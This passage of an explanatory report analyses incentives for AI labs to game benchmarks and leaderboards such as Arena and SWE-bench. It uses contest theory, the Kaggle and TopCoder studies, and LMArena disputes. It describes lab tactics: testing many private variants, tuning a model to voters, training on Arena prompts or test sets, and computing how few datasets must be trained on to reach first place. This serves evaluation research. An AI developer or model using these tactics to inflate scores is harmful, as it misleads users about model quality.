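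Qiu and colleagues say a contestant engages in performance manipulation if the contest leads them to do more mechanistic work, but no more creative work, than they would do working alone with no prize. A well-chosen setting can make a model better in use, so this isn't quite gaming as Chen and colleagues understand it. In the equilibrium, only the less able contestants manipulate.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is so and how steep prizes affect it. In the example, b hours of tuning add 4√b points to anyone's score, so the first hour adds 4 points and the first four hours add 8 in total. An hour of creative work adds half a point for a weak contestant and a full point for a strong one. Both contestants look for the quickest way to reach a target score.

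| Points to add | Weak: hours of tuning | Weak: creative hours | Strong: hours of tuning | Strong: creative hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 12 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Suppose a strong and a weak contestant would each aim for 6 points on their own, and a contest with modest prizes gets them to aim for 12. The strong contestant uses up the easy gains from tuning after four hours and turns to creative work. The weak contestant is still better off tuning and manipulates the benchmark by quadrupling the hours spent on it. If steeper prizes push the target to 20, tuning becomes so unproductive that the weak contestant also turns to creative work.

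Steep prizes reduce manipulation in this sense. Qiu and colleagues also prove that steeper prizes either raise each contestant's average performance or leave it unchanged. But they don't eliminate mechanistic work. The weak contestant in the last row tunes for 16 hours, more than in any other row, and stops counting as a manipulator only because they also spend 8 hours on creative work. A drop in manipulation by this measure therefore does not necessarily mean less gaming in total.

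In this result, "steeper" means that no gap between neighboring prizes gets smaller and at least one gets larger. Raising only the first prize qualifies. Taking money from the second prize to pay for a larger first prize does not, because that narrows the gap between second and third. So the theorem applies when first place becomes more valuable and everything else stays the same, but it is not a reason to prefer winner-take-all to other ways of dividing a fixed sum.

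### What the Kaggle programs show

The nearly 1,500 Kaggle programs come from 28 contests, which averaged 1,745 competitors and $26,000 in prizes. The language model GPT-4.1 mini labeled the techniques, with instructions to call one mechanistic if any data scientist who knew nothing about the competition would have written the same code as a default first move. A stronger model then rechecked the techniques labeled creative and agreed with 63% of the labels. Where the two models disagreed, the stronger model's label was used.

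Most of the work was routine. The average program contained 13.2 mechanistic techniques and 0.9 creative ones. Competitors whom Kaggle classed as experts used 1.87 creative techniques on average, compared with 0.85 for everyone else, partly because experts entered different contests. Within the same contest, experts used 0.41 more creative techniques than other competitors, which is the source of the roughly 50% figure.

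Programs with more creative techniques also tended to score higher. On a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, each creative technique was associated with a score 0.86 points higher, plus a further 0.44 points for experts. Each mechanistic technique was associated with a score 0.05 points higher. These are correlations, and Qiu and colleagues warn that differences in knowledge or computing power could affect both the code and the score.

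A more serious problem is that Kaggle awards expert status according to how many users vote for the code a person has shared. The sample also includes only shared code, which makes up about 3% of all entries. If users vote for inventive code, then sharing it helps a person become an expert, and we should expect to find more of it among experts.

More importantly, none of this tests whether a more valuable first place draws out more creative work. The comparisons are between experts and other people, not between contests with large and small prize gaps, so for now that claim rests on the theory. A rough test might be possible because the contests offered from one to eight prizes, though there were only 28 of them.

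### Why the two models disagree

The two papers differ mainly because only one allows model quality to change. Chen and colleagues assume that effort cannot improve a model, so any extra effort prompted by a larger prize is waste. Qiu and colleagues assume that contestants will run out of easy ways to raise their scores and start improving their models. Neither assumption is based on evidence about AI labs.

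Luck and secrecy explain the other difference, whether the contest settles down at all. B's first move in the three-lab example works because B knows the exact score it has to beat and is certain it can beat it. If performance is partly random, or if A's ability is unknown, B has no exact score to beat, and a little more effort slightly improves its chance of winning.

Suppose the example includes only A and B, and each lab's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Under Lazear and Rosen's tournament condition, both labs settle on adding 0.8 points by gaming when first place is worth $8 million, and 2.6 points when it is worth $16 million. B finishes first 24% of the time in either case, because equal gaming leaves A's 2-point lead unchanged.

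Luck removes the endless chase, but also the outcome in which nobody games. Even when first place is worth only $5 million, each lab now adds about 0.2 points through gaming, where before it added none. With luck, any reward gap does some harm, and gaming grows steadily as first place becomes more valuable.

### Which assumptions fit AI labs

Benchmark scores are noisy measures of quality. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined, the data could not separate the leader from at least one other model. But a lab can still largely predict its score before release, so this noise supports Qiu and colleagues less than it seems to. Anyone can download the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, run a model on them, and compare the result with the published top score. A lab that falls two tasks short can keep training and try again. The choice of tasks may have favored its model by luck,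 but the lab sees the effect in its own results before the release, so it can aim at an exact score much as B does.

Arena's scores depend on visitors' votes, which a lab can't compute for itself, so the contest with luck describes it better. The value of first place should therefore affect the two kinds of leaderboard differently. Where labs can score themselves, they should repeatedly overtake each other by small margins. SWE-bench in 2025 seems to fit this pattern, since the record typically rose by four tasks at a time, but steady progress by several labs would look much the same.

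Labs know a good deal about rivals' released models but much less about the ones in training. Chen and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone's quality, which fits a lab deciding how to respond to a model that came out last week, but not one making plans for next year.

A model's quality is also mostly fixed in the last weeks before a launch, so a lab that wants a few more points will look for them in training aimed at the benchmark. Over a year or two, the lab can develop new methods, and a larger reward for first place gives it some reason to do so. The two papers may both be right, but about different periods of the same project. If so, making first place more valuable would speed up research and also make labs less honest in the final weeks before each release.

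Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that AI tools complicate the optimistic result. The tools make mechanistic work more productive, and in their model, once the tools are good enough, contestants of every ability abandon creative work. A bigger prize then produces only more mechanistic work. The Kaggle contests ended in 2021, before ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the data how close that point is. AI labs have better tools for automating routine work than anyone on Kaggle had, which makes the optimistic result harder to apply to them. But the same tools may by now be able to do some of the work that the paper calls creative, which the model doesn't account for.

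Both models leave out useful work that doesn't raise the score, so they can't show how a more valuable first place would affect a lab's reliability team.

Both models also assume that the rewards stay the same no matter how much the contestants game the ranking. On a real leaderboard, the rewards depend on whether people believe the ranking. If buyers learned that first place mostly reflected preparation for the test, they could start to ignore it, and the reward gap would shrink without any change to the rules. The interviews in *The Trust Paradox* suggest that this correction is weak, at least among researchers, since all eight interviewees were still using rankings they no longer trusted.

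## What happens as more labs compete?

The examples so far used two or three labs, but the Arena records that Raman and colleagues studied cover 422 models from 59 organizations. A new competitor lowers every other lab's chance of coming first, which by itself makes effort less worthwhile. But if the newcomer ranks just behind the leader, the closer race makes effort more worthwhile.

### Equal labs

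Economists often use the Tullock contest, in which a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. If all labs together spend $10 million, a lab that spends $2 million has a 20% chance of first place, and only first place wins a prize. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) notes that this contest is Lazear and Rosen's tournament with a particular distribution of luck.

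Let V be the value of first place, e the lab's spending and S the spending of all its rivals. The lab's expected profit is

V · e/(e + S) − e.

Another dollar raises its chance of winning by S/(e + S)². The lab keeps spending until that extra chance, multiplied by the prize, is worth exactly a dollar. With n equal labs, S is (n − 1)e, and the condition becomes

e = V · (n − 1)/n².

All the labs together spend V · (n − 1)/n. *The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) derives both formulas. For a prize of $100 million, they give the following amounts.

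| Equal labs | Each lab spends | All labs spend | Each lab's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 5 | $16 million | $80 million | $4 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | $1 million |

Each lab spends less when more labs compete, because each dollar buys a smaller share of the larger total spending. Total spending still rises because the newcomers add more than the other labs cut. When the field grows from two labs to five, the original two together cut their spending by $18 million, while the three newcomers spend $48 million.

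For someone who uses a single model, the amount each lab spends on gaming the leaderboard matters more than the total across labs. If gaming and reliability work share a budget, a lab that gains less from another leaderboard point spends less on gaming and has more left for reliability. The standard result, that each lab spends less as more labs compete, is therefore mildly reassuring about each lab, even though the field as a whole wastes more.

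But it holds the prize fixed, and labs may be entering because the prize has grown. Corchón also lets competitors choose between the contest and some other work. If the other work would earn a lab $4 million and the prize is $100 million, labs enter until there are five, each spending $16 million. If the prize rises to $400 million, the field grows to ten and each lab spends $36 million, so the number of labs and the effort from each rise together.

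The result also depends on luck playing a large part in who wins. In a version of Tullock's contest that leaves less to luck, each lab's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that when the power is 2 or more, equal competitors together spend the full value of the prize on average, whether there are two of them or twenty.

### Weak labs and clear leaders

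Labs differ in how much a dollar of effort achieves. In Tullock's contest, the condition for the best level of spending can then be rewritten as

e = p(1 − p) · V,

where p is the lab's own chance of winning. A lab with an even chance spends 25% of the prize. A lab with a 10% chance spends only 9%, and so does a lab with a 90% chance. If one of two labs gets nine times as much from every dollar, both spend 9% of the prize, exactly what each would spend in a field of ten equal labs.

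Economists call this the discouragement effect. The weaker lab cuts much of its effort because spending adds little to its chance of winning, and the leader eases off because it is unlikely to lose.

Some labs stop trying altogether. By Corchón's formula, a lab facing two equal leaders stays out if its effort costs at least twice as much as theirs. Against ten equal leaders, it stays out if its effort costs at least about 11% more. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a corresponding rule for competitors who value the prize differently, and notes that at least two competitors always remain active.

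Drugov and Ryvkin doubt that the discouragement effect is general. Among the commonly used models, they find that only one and its mathematical equivalents fully follow the usual account. In others, total effort can rise as competitors become less equal. They also cite mixed evidence from sports. A star's presence seems to have hurt other competitors' performance in golf and chess but improved it in sprinting and swimming.

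Laboratory evidence supports the idea that uneven contests discourage underdogs, but not that they make favorites relax. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, found that people put in less effort against a stronger opponent than against an equal one, but just as much against a weaker opponent as against an equal one.

### What contestants do when rivals arrive

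The best evidence on the number of competitors comes from TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 contestants in 755 contests with cash prizes. TopCoder assigned people at random to contests of different sizes, so differences in performance between larger and smaller contests are unlikely to reflect who chose to enter.

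Most contestants did worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled did better. According to the paper, a contestant of middling skill is already in a close contest and expects little profit, which leaves little room for extra effort. A very skilled contestant usually wins comfortably and so has room to work somewhat harder to stay ahead of more rivals.

Theories differ on how the strongest contestants respond to more competitors. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) models an organizer who decides how many contestants to shortlist. In this model, even the strongest contestant tries less as the shortlist grows, and a winner-take-all contest between two people draws the most effort from any one person.

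A larger field may still produce a better winner. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) found in 9,661 software contests that adding rivals reduced effort but made an exceptionally good solution more likely. On a leaderboard, some exceptional results are due to luck. Xu and colleagues advise labs to claim the state of the art only if their lead is larger than the amount by which luck inflates a winner's score, and few leads on a crowded leaderboard would be that large.

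These programmers had only a short time to solve a set problem, while an AI lab can spend months preparing for a benchmark. The direction of the programmers' reactions is therefore more informative about labs than the size.

### The number of rivals and their distance

In Tullock's contest, equal labs stay level no matter how many enter, so it can't separate the effect of the number of labs from the effect of how close the race is. The earlier contest, in which each score has a random error of 2 points and first place pays $6 million more than any other place, can separate them. The table shows how much one more point is worth to a lab when the field is level and when one lab leads everyone else by 6 points.

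| Number of labs | Any lab in a level field | A leader 6 points ahead | Each lab behind that leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.85 million | $0.09 million | $0.09 million |
| 5 | $0.70 million | $0.26 million | $0.08 million |
| 10 | $0.46 million | $0.43 million | $0.07 million |

When labs are evenly matched, an extra benchmark point becomes less valuable as more labs compete, as in Tullock's contest. But a clear leader gains more from an extra point when it has more rivals, because a single rival 6 points behind is unlikely to catch up, while one of nine such rivals may well get lucky. The strongest TopCoder contestants reacted to added competitors in the same direction as this leader would.

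How close the race is has the larger effect on every lab except the leader of a large field. In a field of ten, an ordinary lab gains almost seven times as much from another point when all the labs are level as when one lab is 6 points ahead. A close race therefore gives many labs a strong reason to game the benchmark, while in a race with a clear leader, mainly the leader has that reason.

If luck plays no part, closer scores matter because they lower the cost of overtaking, which Chen and colleagues compare with the reward gap at each place. In a hypothetical example, labs' ungamed scores are evenly spaced from 70 to 80, and raising a score by x points costs $(x²/4) million. The rewards fall in equal steps, with first place worth $10 million more than last. With three labs, overtaking costs $6.25 million and gains $5 million, so nobody games. With six labs, overtaking costs $1 million and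 gains $2 million, so it is no longer stable for every lab to leave the benchmark alone. Halving the distance between neighbors halves the reward for passing one but cuts the cost to a quarter.

These effects depend on how close the labs' scores are. Additional labs would cause none of them if they scored 30 points below the others and left the rewards at the top unchanged. One lab can also crowd the leaderboard by entering several versions of its model, a practice that *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* examines, so the number of models overstates the number of competitors.

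On a crowded leaderboard, a model can move up several places without improving. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested how a model's rank in a preference-based ranking changes when someone adds ten copies of another, carefully chosen model. Models typically gained between one and seven places, but one jumped from 19th to 4th.

### Competing on several skills

Raman and colleagues assume that each lab divides its investment among skills such as coding, math and writing. A lab's reward is its average chance of winning a comparison with each rival, with some skills weighted more than others, minus the cost of its investment.

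In Tullock's contest, labs compete for one prize, so if they are all equal, each lab's chance of winning falls as more labs enter. When labs compete on average win rate instead, the average doesn't shrink as more enter, so equal labs each have the same reason to invest in a field of ten as in a field of two.

A small improvement is still worth more against a closely matched rival. Under the Bradley–Terry curve, its value against one rival is proportional to p(1 − p), the same expression that determines spending in Tullock's contest. This expression equals 0.25 when the two models are rated equally, 0.21 when they are 150 rating points apart, and 0.08 when they are 400 points apart. A lab therefore has the most to gain from improving a skill on which it is close to many rivals.

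Each lab can settle on a fixed amount to invest if returns diminish quickly enough relative to how sharply the evaluation separates models. If even a tiny advantage almost guarantees a win, the labs may keep leapfrogging each other, as in the contest without luck.

Whether labs build similar models depends on which skills each finds easy to improve. If all labs turn investment into skills in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which their models have identical strengths. Labs with different advantages may specialize. In one of the paper's examples, two labs are each four times as productive as the other at a different skill, and each invests only in the skill where it has the advantage.

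However, a shared leaderboard can lead labs to build similar models even when they use different methods. In another example, two labs spend all their money on different inputs and end up with almost the same balance of skills.

### Do the models differ in practice?

The Arena records run from March 2024 to September 2026. Raman and colleagues focused on eight categories, including coding, math, creative writing and instruction following. They took the highest-rated model from each lab and adjusted for its overall strength and each category's general level. The remaining strengths and weaknesses were about as similar between labs as if they had been assigned at random.

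Some labs had similar strengths. Google's and Meta's models were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak at coding and math. OpenAI's and Anthropic's did better at following instructions and handling long requests. Some differences lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of lab and category, the lab stayed on the same side of the average in every quarter. Overall, specialization rose and then fell.

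Meanwhile, the ratings moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, over the 20th by 61%, and over the 50th by 66%. Part of this may be because the list grew, since the 50th of 400 models should be closer to the top than the 50th of 100. But the number of labs within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so the narrowing wasn't just due to a few labs entering more models.

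By the earlier arithmetic, that should have reduced the effort needed to overtake. Whether gaming became more worthwhile also depends on how the reward gap changed. It may have shrunk, judging by usage data from OpenRouter, where traffic spread across more labs. Raman and colleagues measure this spread with an "effective number" of labs, which is 2 if two labs have equal shares but only about 1.2 if they split the market 90 to 10. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of labs rose 2.7-fold, and the same measure for models rose 2.4-fold.

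The wider spread suggests that first place brings in a smaller share of customers than before. But prices could explain some of the spread, and OpenRouter sometimes chooses the model for the customer.

### Catching up

Raman and colleagues also tested whether labs improve most where they are furthest behind. They looked at 106 cases, across 12 labs, in which a new model became its lab's highest rated. For each category, they compared the new model's improvement over the lab's previous best model with the gap between that previous model and the best rival. They controlled for each lab's usual pattern in each category and for general progress in each quarter.

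The catch-up coefficient was 0.48, meaning that for every 10 points further behind a lab was in a category, its next top model improved by 4.8 more points there. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 labs and in every alternative version of the test.

Noise could produce such a pattern. If an old model's math rating was too low by chance, the lab would seem far behind and then seem to improve a lot. To check, Raman and colleagues randomly split 116,257 Arena comparisons into two halves and rated the same models separately on each. Any catch-up between the halves had to be noise, and its coefficient was only about 0.10, too small to explain the result.

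That check accounts for rating errors but not for real one-off weaknesses. A lab might release a model that is unusually weak at math for that lab, then return to normal with the next one. The lab would seem to be catching up with its rivals even if it had ignored them.

Another test in the paper makes this explanation more plausible. The paper separated the old model's rating from the best rival's and found no evidence that a stronger rival led to a stronger new model (estimated effect −0.08, standard error 0.12). Labs seem to repair their own weaknesses, but the repairs aren't evidence that competition causes them.

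The study is observational, and Raman and colleagues say it does not establish that leaderboards caused any of these changes. Labs copy each other's published methods, hire each other's staff and buy the same chips, all of which could bring their models closer together even without a ranking. The theory also does not cover a lab that wants to be first, which might neglect a category in which it is far behind and spend the money on passing the leader in another.

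Arena ratings can't show whether a model has become better at math or better at winning Arena's math votes. Gaming the votes would therefore look like catching up, and it would narrow the rating gaps just as real improvement would.

New tests of the old models could help show how much of the catch-up is real. For each of the 106 changes, researchers could give the outgoing and incoming models new tasks from people's work, in the same eight categories and never shown to the labs. Judges who did not know which model was which could compare the answers with those of the best rival at the time, which would put the results on Arena's scale. If labs were 4.8 points better on these tasks too, the catch-up would be real. If they were only 1 point better, most of it would be gaming or a better fit to the tastes of Arena's visitors.

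To find out whether the leaderboard caused the improvement, researchers would need a change that labs could not foresee, such as Arena adding a new category without notice. They could then compare progress in that category before and after the announcement, both on Arena and on the fresh tasks. Including questions that a model cannot know the answer to would also show whether models from labs that climbed quickly had become worse at abstaining.

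## What do labs do to climb, and how far does it move them?

Labs do much of their climbing before they publicly name a model. Singh and colleagues give the fullest account, using records of about 2 million of Arena's head-to-head comparisons, which it calls battles. Their leaderboard snapshots covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

### Testing many variants

Arena lets labs test unreleased models on its visitors under code names, but leaves these tests out of its published records. To find them, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions did not affect the ranking. A model code-named "goose", for example, answered that it was Llama, developed by Meta.

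| Company | Private models found |
|---|---|
| Meta | 43 (27 of them on the main text ranking) |
| Google | 10 |
| Amazon | 7 |
| Cohere | 6 |
| OpenAI | 3 |
| Nvidia | 2 |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba, StepFun | 1 each |

The researchers found none from academic labs. Meta was about to launch Llama 4, so its count is probably higher than usual, and companies with no launch that spring may have tested more at other times. Cohere's text models were there for the researchers' own experiments. The method also depends on models correctly naming their developer, and 14 models did not give a usable answer.

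Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice is older. Google took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google took it back the next day with another new model. A lab could hardly build two leading models in a week, so Google may have been testing several at once.

None of this clearly broke a written rule. The site's policy (LMSYS, 2024) let a lab test an unreleased model anonymously, see the result in private and withdraw the model, but it described these steps for one model at a time. Singh and colleagues believe that only some labs knew they could enter several. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any lab could enter several, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

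### What picking the best is worth

If a lab enters N equally good variants, their ratings will still differ because different visitors vote on them. If this chance variation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest-rated variant will on average score c · σ points too high, where c is 0.56 for two variants, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and about 2 for 27.

The size of σ depends on the number of votes. In November 2026, Arena gave its top model a margin of ±10 points after 4,273 votes. If that is a 95% interval, σ is about 5 points. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so σ would be about 10.5 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires before listing a model.

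Real variants differ in quality, which widens the spread of scores. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a Cohere model with 32 billion parameters, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap gives a standard deviation of 27, but this estimate is very rough because it comes from a single pair and part of the gap was noise.

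| Variants tested | Equal variants, 4,273 votes each | Equal variants, 1,000 votes each | Unequal variants (σ = 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 6 points | 15 points |
| 5 | 6 points | 12 points | 31 points |
| 10 | 8 points | 16 points | 42 points |
| 27 | 10 points | 21 points | 54 points |

LMArena estimates that a lab testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points. The same arithmetic gives 14, so the two estimates of the gain from luck alone are close.

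Singh and colleagues got much larger but inconsistent numbers from simulations. They write in one passage that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena objected that the simulated spread was arbitrary and had nothing to do with Arena. Gaining 100 points from 10 variants would need a σ of 65, well above anything the experiments found. Gaining 50 from 20 needs a σ of 27, which matches the two Cohere versions.

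When a lab picks the best of several unequal variants, part of the gain comes from luck and part from finding a model that Arena's visitors prefer. LMArena considers finding that model a service to everyone, but it benefits users only to the extent that they want what Arena's visitors want.

The part of a model's advantage that comes from luck also shrinks as new votes come in. If Arena combines 1,000 votes from private testing with 1,000 cast after release, a 16-point advantage from luck would fall to 8 points, and with 9,000 new votes it would fall to less than 2. But labs announce their models, and journalists write about them, while the score is new and the advantage has not yet shrunk much.

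A small gain in points can move a model up several places near the top of a leaderboard. On November 22, 2026, only 34 points separated the first and fifteenth models on Arena. With 11 more points, the fifteenth, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, would have tied for sixth, and with 16 more it would have been fifth.

### The rules since 2025

The operator, LMArena, responded to the criticism partly by writing its practice into a revised *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which stated that every lab could test multiple variants before release. If a lab had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena also promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

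Arena's rules as of late October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, are broader on this point but less exact. When a lab has tested a model anonymously, Arena now marks the model's score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", without giving a number. Labs may still test several variants, with no stated limit beyond what the system can handle, and Arena still reports the results to them privately.

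Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to cap the number of variants a lab can test at a time, perhaps at three, and to publish every score permanently. Arena adopted neither proposal, but it did adopt their request for a public list of retired models. Arena therefore openly permits labs to test many variants and publish the best, and it tells its visitors that AI companies do this.

Some changes are harder to interpret. In April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) said that a lab could choose its model's system prompt (the standing instructions the model works under) and that new and leading models might appear in more battles. The October text leaves out both statements, but both practices may have continued.

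### Tuning to voters' tastes

A lab can also build a variant specifically for Arena's visitors. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick jumped to second place, which confused users who didn't find it that good. The likely reason, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that the model on Arena was a version "optimized for conversationality", slightly different from the one users could get.

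In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operator said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model for human preference, and that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers." The operator did not name a rule that Meta had broken, but said it was updating its policies to prevent a repeat. Today, a lab that wants a ranking before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs.

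The operator also added the ordinary version of Maverick, which ranked 260th out of 427 in November 2026. Most of the models above it were newer, but more than 30 were older, including a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. The ordinary version would therefore have ranked below 30th when Maverick was released, while the customized one came second. This comparison is rough because the voters and the ranking method have changed since then, but the gap is still much larger than in any other documented case of climbing.

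Visitors preferred the customized version, so it was arguably a better model for casual conversation. But the people who downloaded Maverick got none of that improvement, so the high rank was wrong for them.

### Training on what visitors ask

A lab can tune a model for Arena more easily if it knows what Arena's visitors ask. A lab that runs its own model can record every request Arena sends to the model. But labs whose models ran on another company's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data from their models' battles.

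Some models also appeared far more often than others. According to Singh and colleagues, on some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of all battles, while no model from Reka, a small startup, ever exceeded 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. All 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

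LMArena said the paper wrongly put the share of open models at 8.8%, and gave the correct figure as 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions. The 8.8% covers only models whose developers publish more than the weights. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to almost 39%.

Labs that enter more variants get more data as well as more scores. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Labs get less data when their models are retired. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to be dropped in this way.

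One month's Arena requests help predict the next month's. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. The topics lean toward what Arena's visitors enjoy. For example, one published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters the same amount of training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it drawn from Arena battles. They tested the copies on 500 difficult requests from Arena-Hard, a test set that Arena's operator compiled from visitors' questions. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size.

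| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled. The same increase against the same opponent on Arena itself would raise a model's rating by about 205 points. LMArena replied that the experiment does not show such a gain on Arena, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes. LMArena is right that the experiment does not establish the size of any gain on Arena, and Reiter's *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* is wrong to describe the result as a doubling of Arena scores. But Arena-Hard results closely track Arena's rankings, so it would be surprising if none of the gain carried over.

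Singh and colleagues conclude from the MMLU scores that the gains are specific to Arena. That seems too strong, because MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, and a model could get better at answering people's everyday requests without improving on it. A fairer check would have used requests from people who had never visited Arena.

This is training on the test task, and it breaks no rule. Arena states in its policy that it shares conversations with labs that test unreleased models "to help them improve their models". On benchmarks with fixed answers, very little such training may be enough to change the rankings, as Chen and colleagues' pronoun test suggested.

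### Training on the test itself

Researchers call it contamination when a model trains on the test set, and it can happen by accident. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the solutions may be in any large collection of code that a lab gathers for training. Because the leading labs keep their training data secret, outsiders can rarely tell how much contamination there is, let alone whether it was deliberate.

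*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how much of a benchmark a lab would have to train on to reach first place. It treats a benchmark made up of many datasets, such as MMLU with its 57 subjects, as an election. Each dataset is a voter that ranks the models, and training on a dataset is like bribing that voter to rank the lab's model first.

When a leaderboard uses a plain average, a lab can easily find the fewest subjects whose answers it must train on to take first place, by starting with those where its model has the most room for improvement. Suppose the model averages 70% over the 57 subjects and the leader averages 75%. The model is 5 × 57 = 285 points short in total. If it scores 40% on each of its five weakest subjects, training on their answers could add 60 points each, or 300 in all, which is enough for first place.

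Other ways of combining the results are harder to exploit. Mean win rate averages the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset, so beating every rival by a huge margin counts no more than beating them narrowly. Pairwise majority puts a model first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the datasets. The study calculated the number of datasets for every model on two leaderboards, one with 22 models and the other with 4,507, and these are the medians.

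| How the leaderboard combines results | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The median model is far from first place, so these numbers overstate how well the benchmarks hold up against a serious contender. With a plain average, three of the 22 MMLU models (14%) could come first by training on five subjects or fewer, though one of them was already first and needed no training. With mean win rate, only the leader (5%) meets that standard.

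The study also proves that finding the smallest set of datasets to train on under mean win rate is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that no known method is fast in every case, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. This offers leaderboards little protection, because the result concerns the worst case, and the time needed only becomes hopeless when there are many datasets. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 tasks, which can be combined in about 17 million ways, few enough for a computer to try them all. For MMLU's 57 subjects, the researchers found exact answers with standard optimization software. A lab also doesn't need the smallest set, since it can train on more datasets than necessary, or on all of them.

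The calculation also favors a lab that cheats, because it assumes that training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100% and does no harm elsewhere. In practice, leaked answers may help only partly, and they can make a model worse at other tasks. The study shows how much of a benchmark a lab would need to compromise under these assumptions, but not how often any lab has done it.

Labs also have some freedom in how they run a test. Reiter says OpenAI reported a much higher score for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified than an outside researcher got by running the benchmark himself. Reiter considers this gaming, but concedes that OpenAI's changes to the test could perhaps be justified. Either way, the changes made the score hard to compare with those of other models.

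### How much of the ranking is real?

Gaming cannot account for the whole ranking. Arena's November page lists Granite 4.1 8B, a small model, at 1,305 points, 222 below the leader. Even with just 1,000 votes per variant, a lab would need a variant that scored 21 standard deviations above the average to close that gap by luck.

Luck from private testing also matters much less for established models than for new ones. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Claude Opus 4.6 with 1,503 points after 84,188 votes and the newly added Claude Fable 5.2 with the same score after 5,216. If Anthropic had picked each of them from ten equally strong variants after 1,000 votes per variant, the remaining advantage from luck would be 0.2 points for Opus 4.6 and 3 points for Fable 5.2. Three points was more than the gap between seventh and tenth place that week.

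Training on Arena-like data could matter far more, since the Arena-Hard experiment implies a gain of 205 points, nearly the whole gap between Granite and the leader. But Singh and colleagues think many labs probably already use such data, and if rivals all gain about the same amount, their order stays the same. The data should mainly give companies that receive a lot of it an advantage over groups that receive very little, such as universities. Those companies also have far more computing power and staff, so nobody can say how much of their lead comes from the data.

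People can also try to raise or lower a model's rank by voting dishonestly. Earlier studies that Singh and colleagues cite found voting leaderboards vulnerable to this.

The Decoder reports that one critic found Claude 3.5 among the strongest models for everyday use when it ranked much lower on Arena, while some small models that knew little about the world were near the top. One person's impressions are weak evidence, but the complaint fits the case of Maverick, whose ordinary version ranked far below the one that voters liked.

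When two labs have similar access to data, a gap of 100 points or more between their models on Arena probably reflects mostly a real difference in how well the models answer visitors' requests. A gap of less than about 20 points between new models could easily come from selection and tuning, and in November 2026 the gap between first place and about sixth was that small. Maverick showed that even a large gap can mislead when a lab submits a model that nobody else can use.

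There is less evidence about what labs do to climb benchmarks with fixed answers, and less reason to trust the ranking of the top models. A lab can privately run such a test as often as it likes and see which of its variants scores best without collecting votes.

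## Can the operator make gaming unprofitable?

A leaderboard operator usually cannot change what first place is worth, because customers and investors decide that. But it chooses the test, sets the rules for entry, and controls what readers learn about the entries. It can also train the models itself before testing them.

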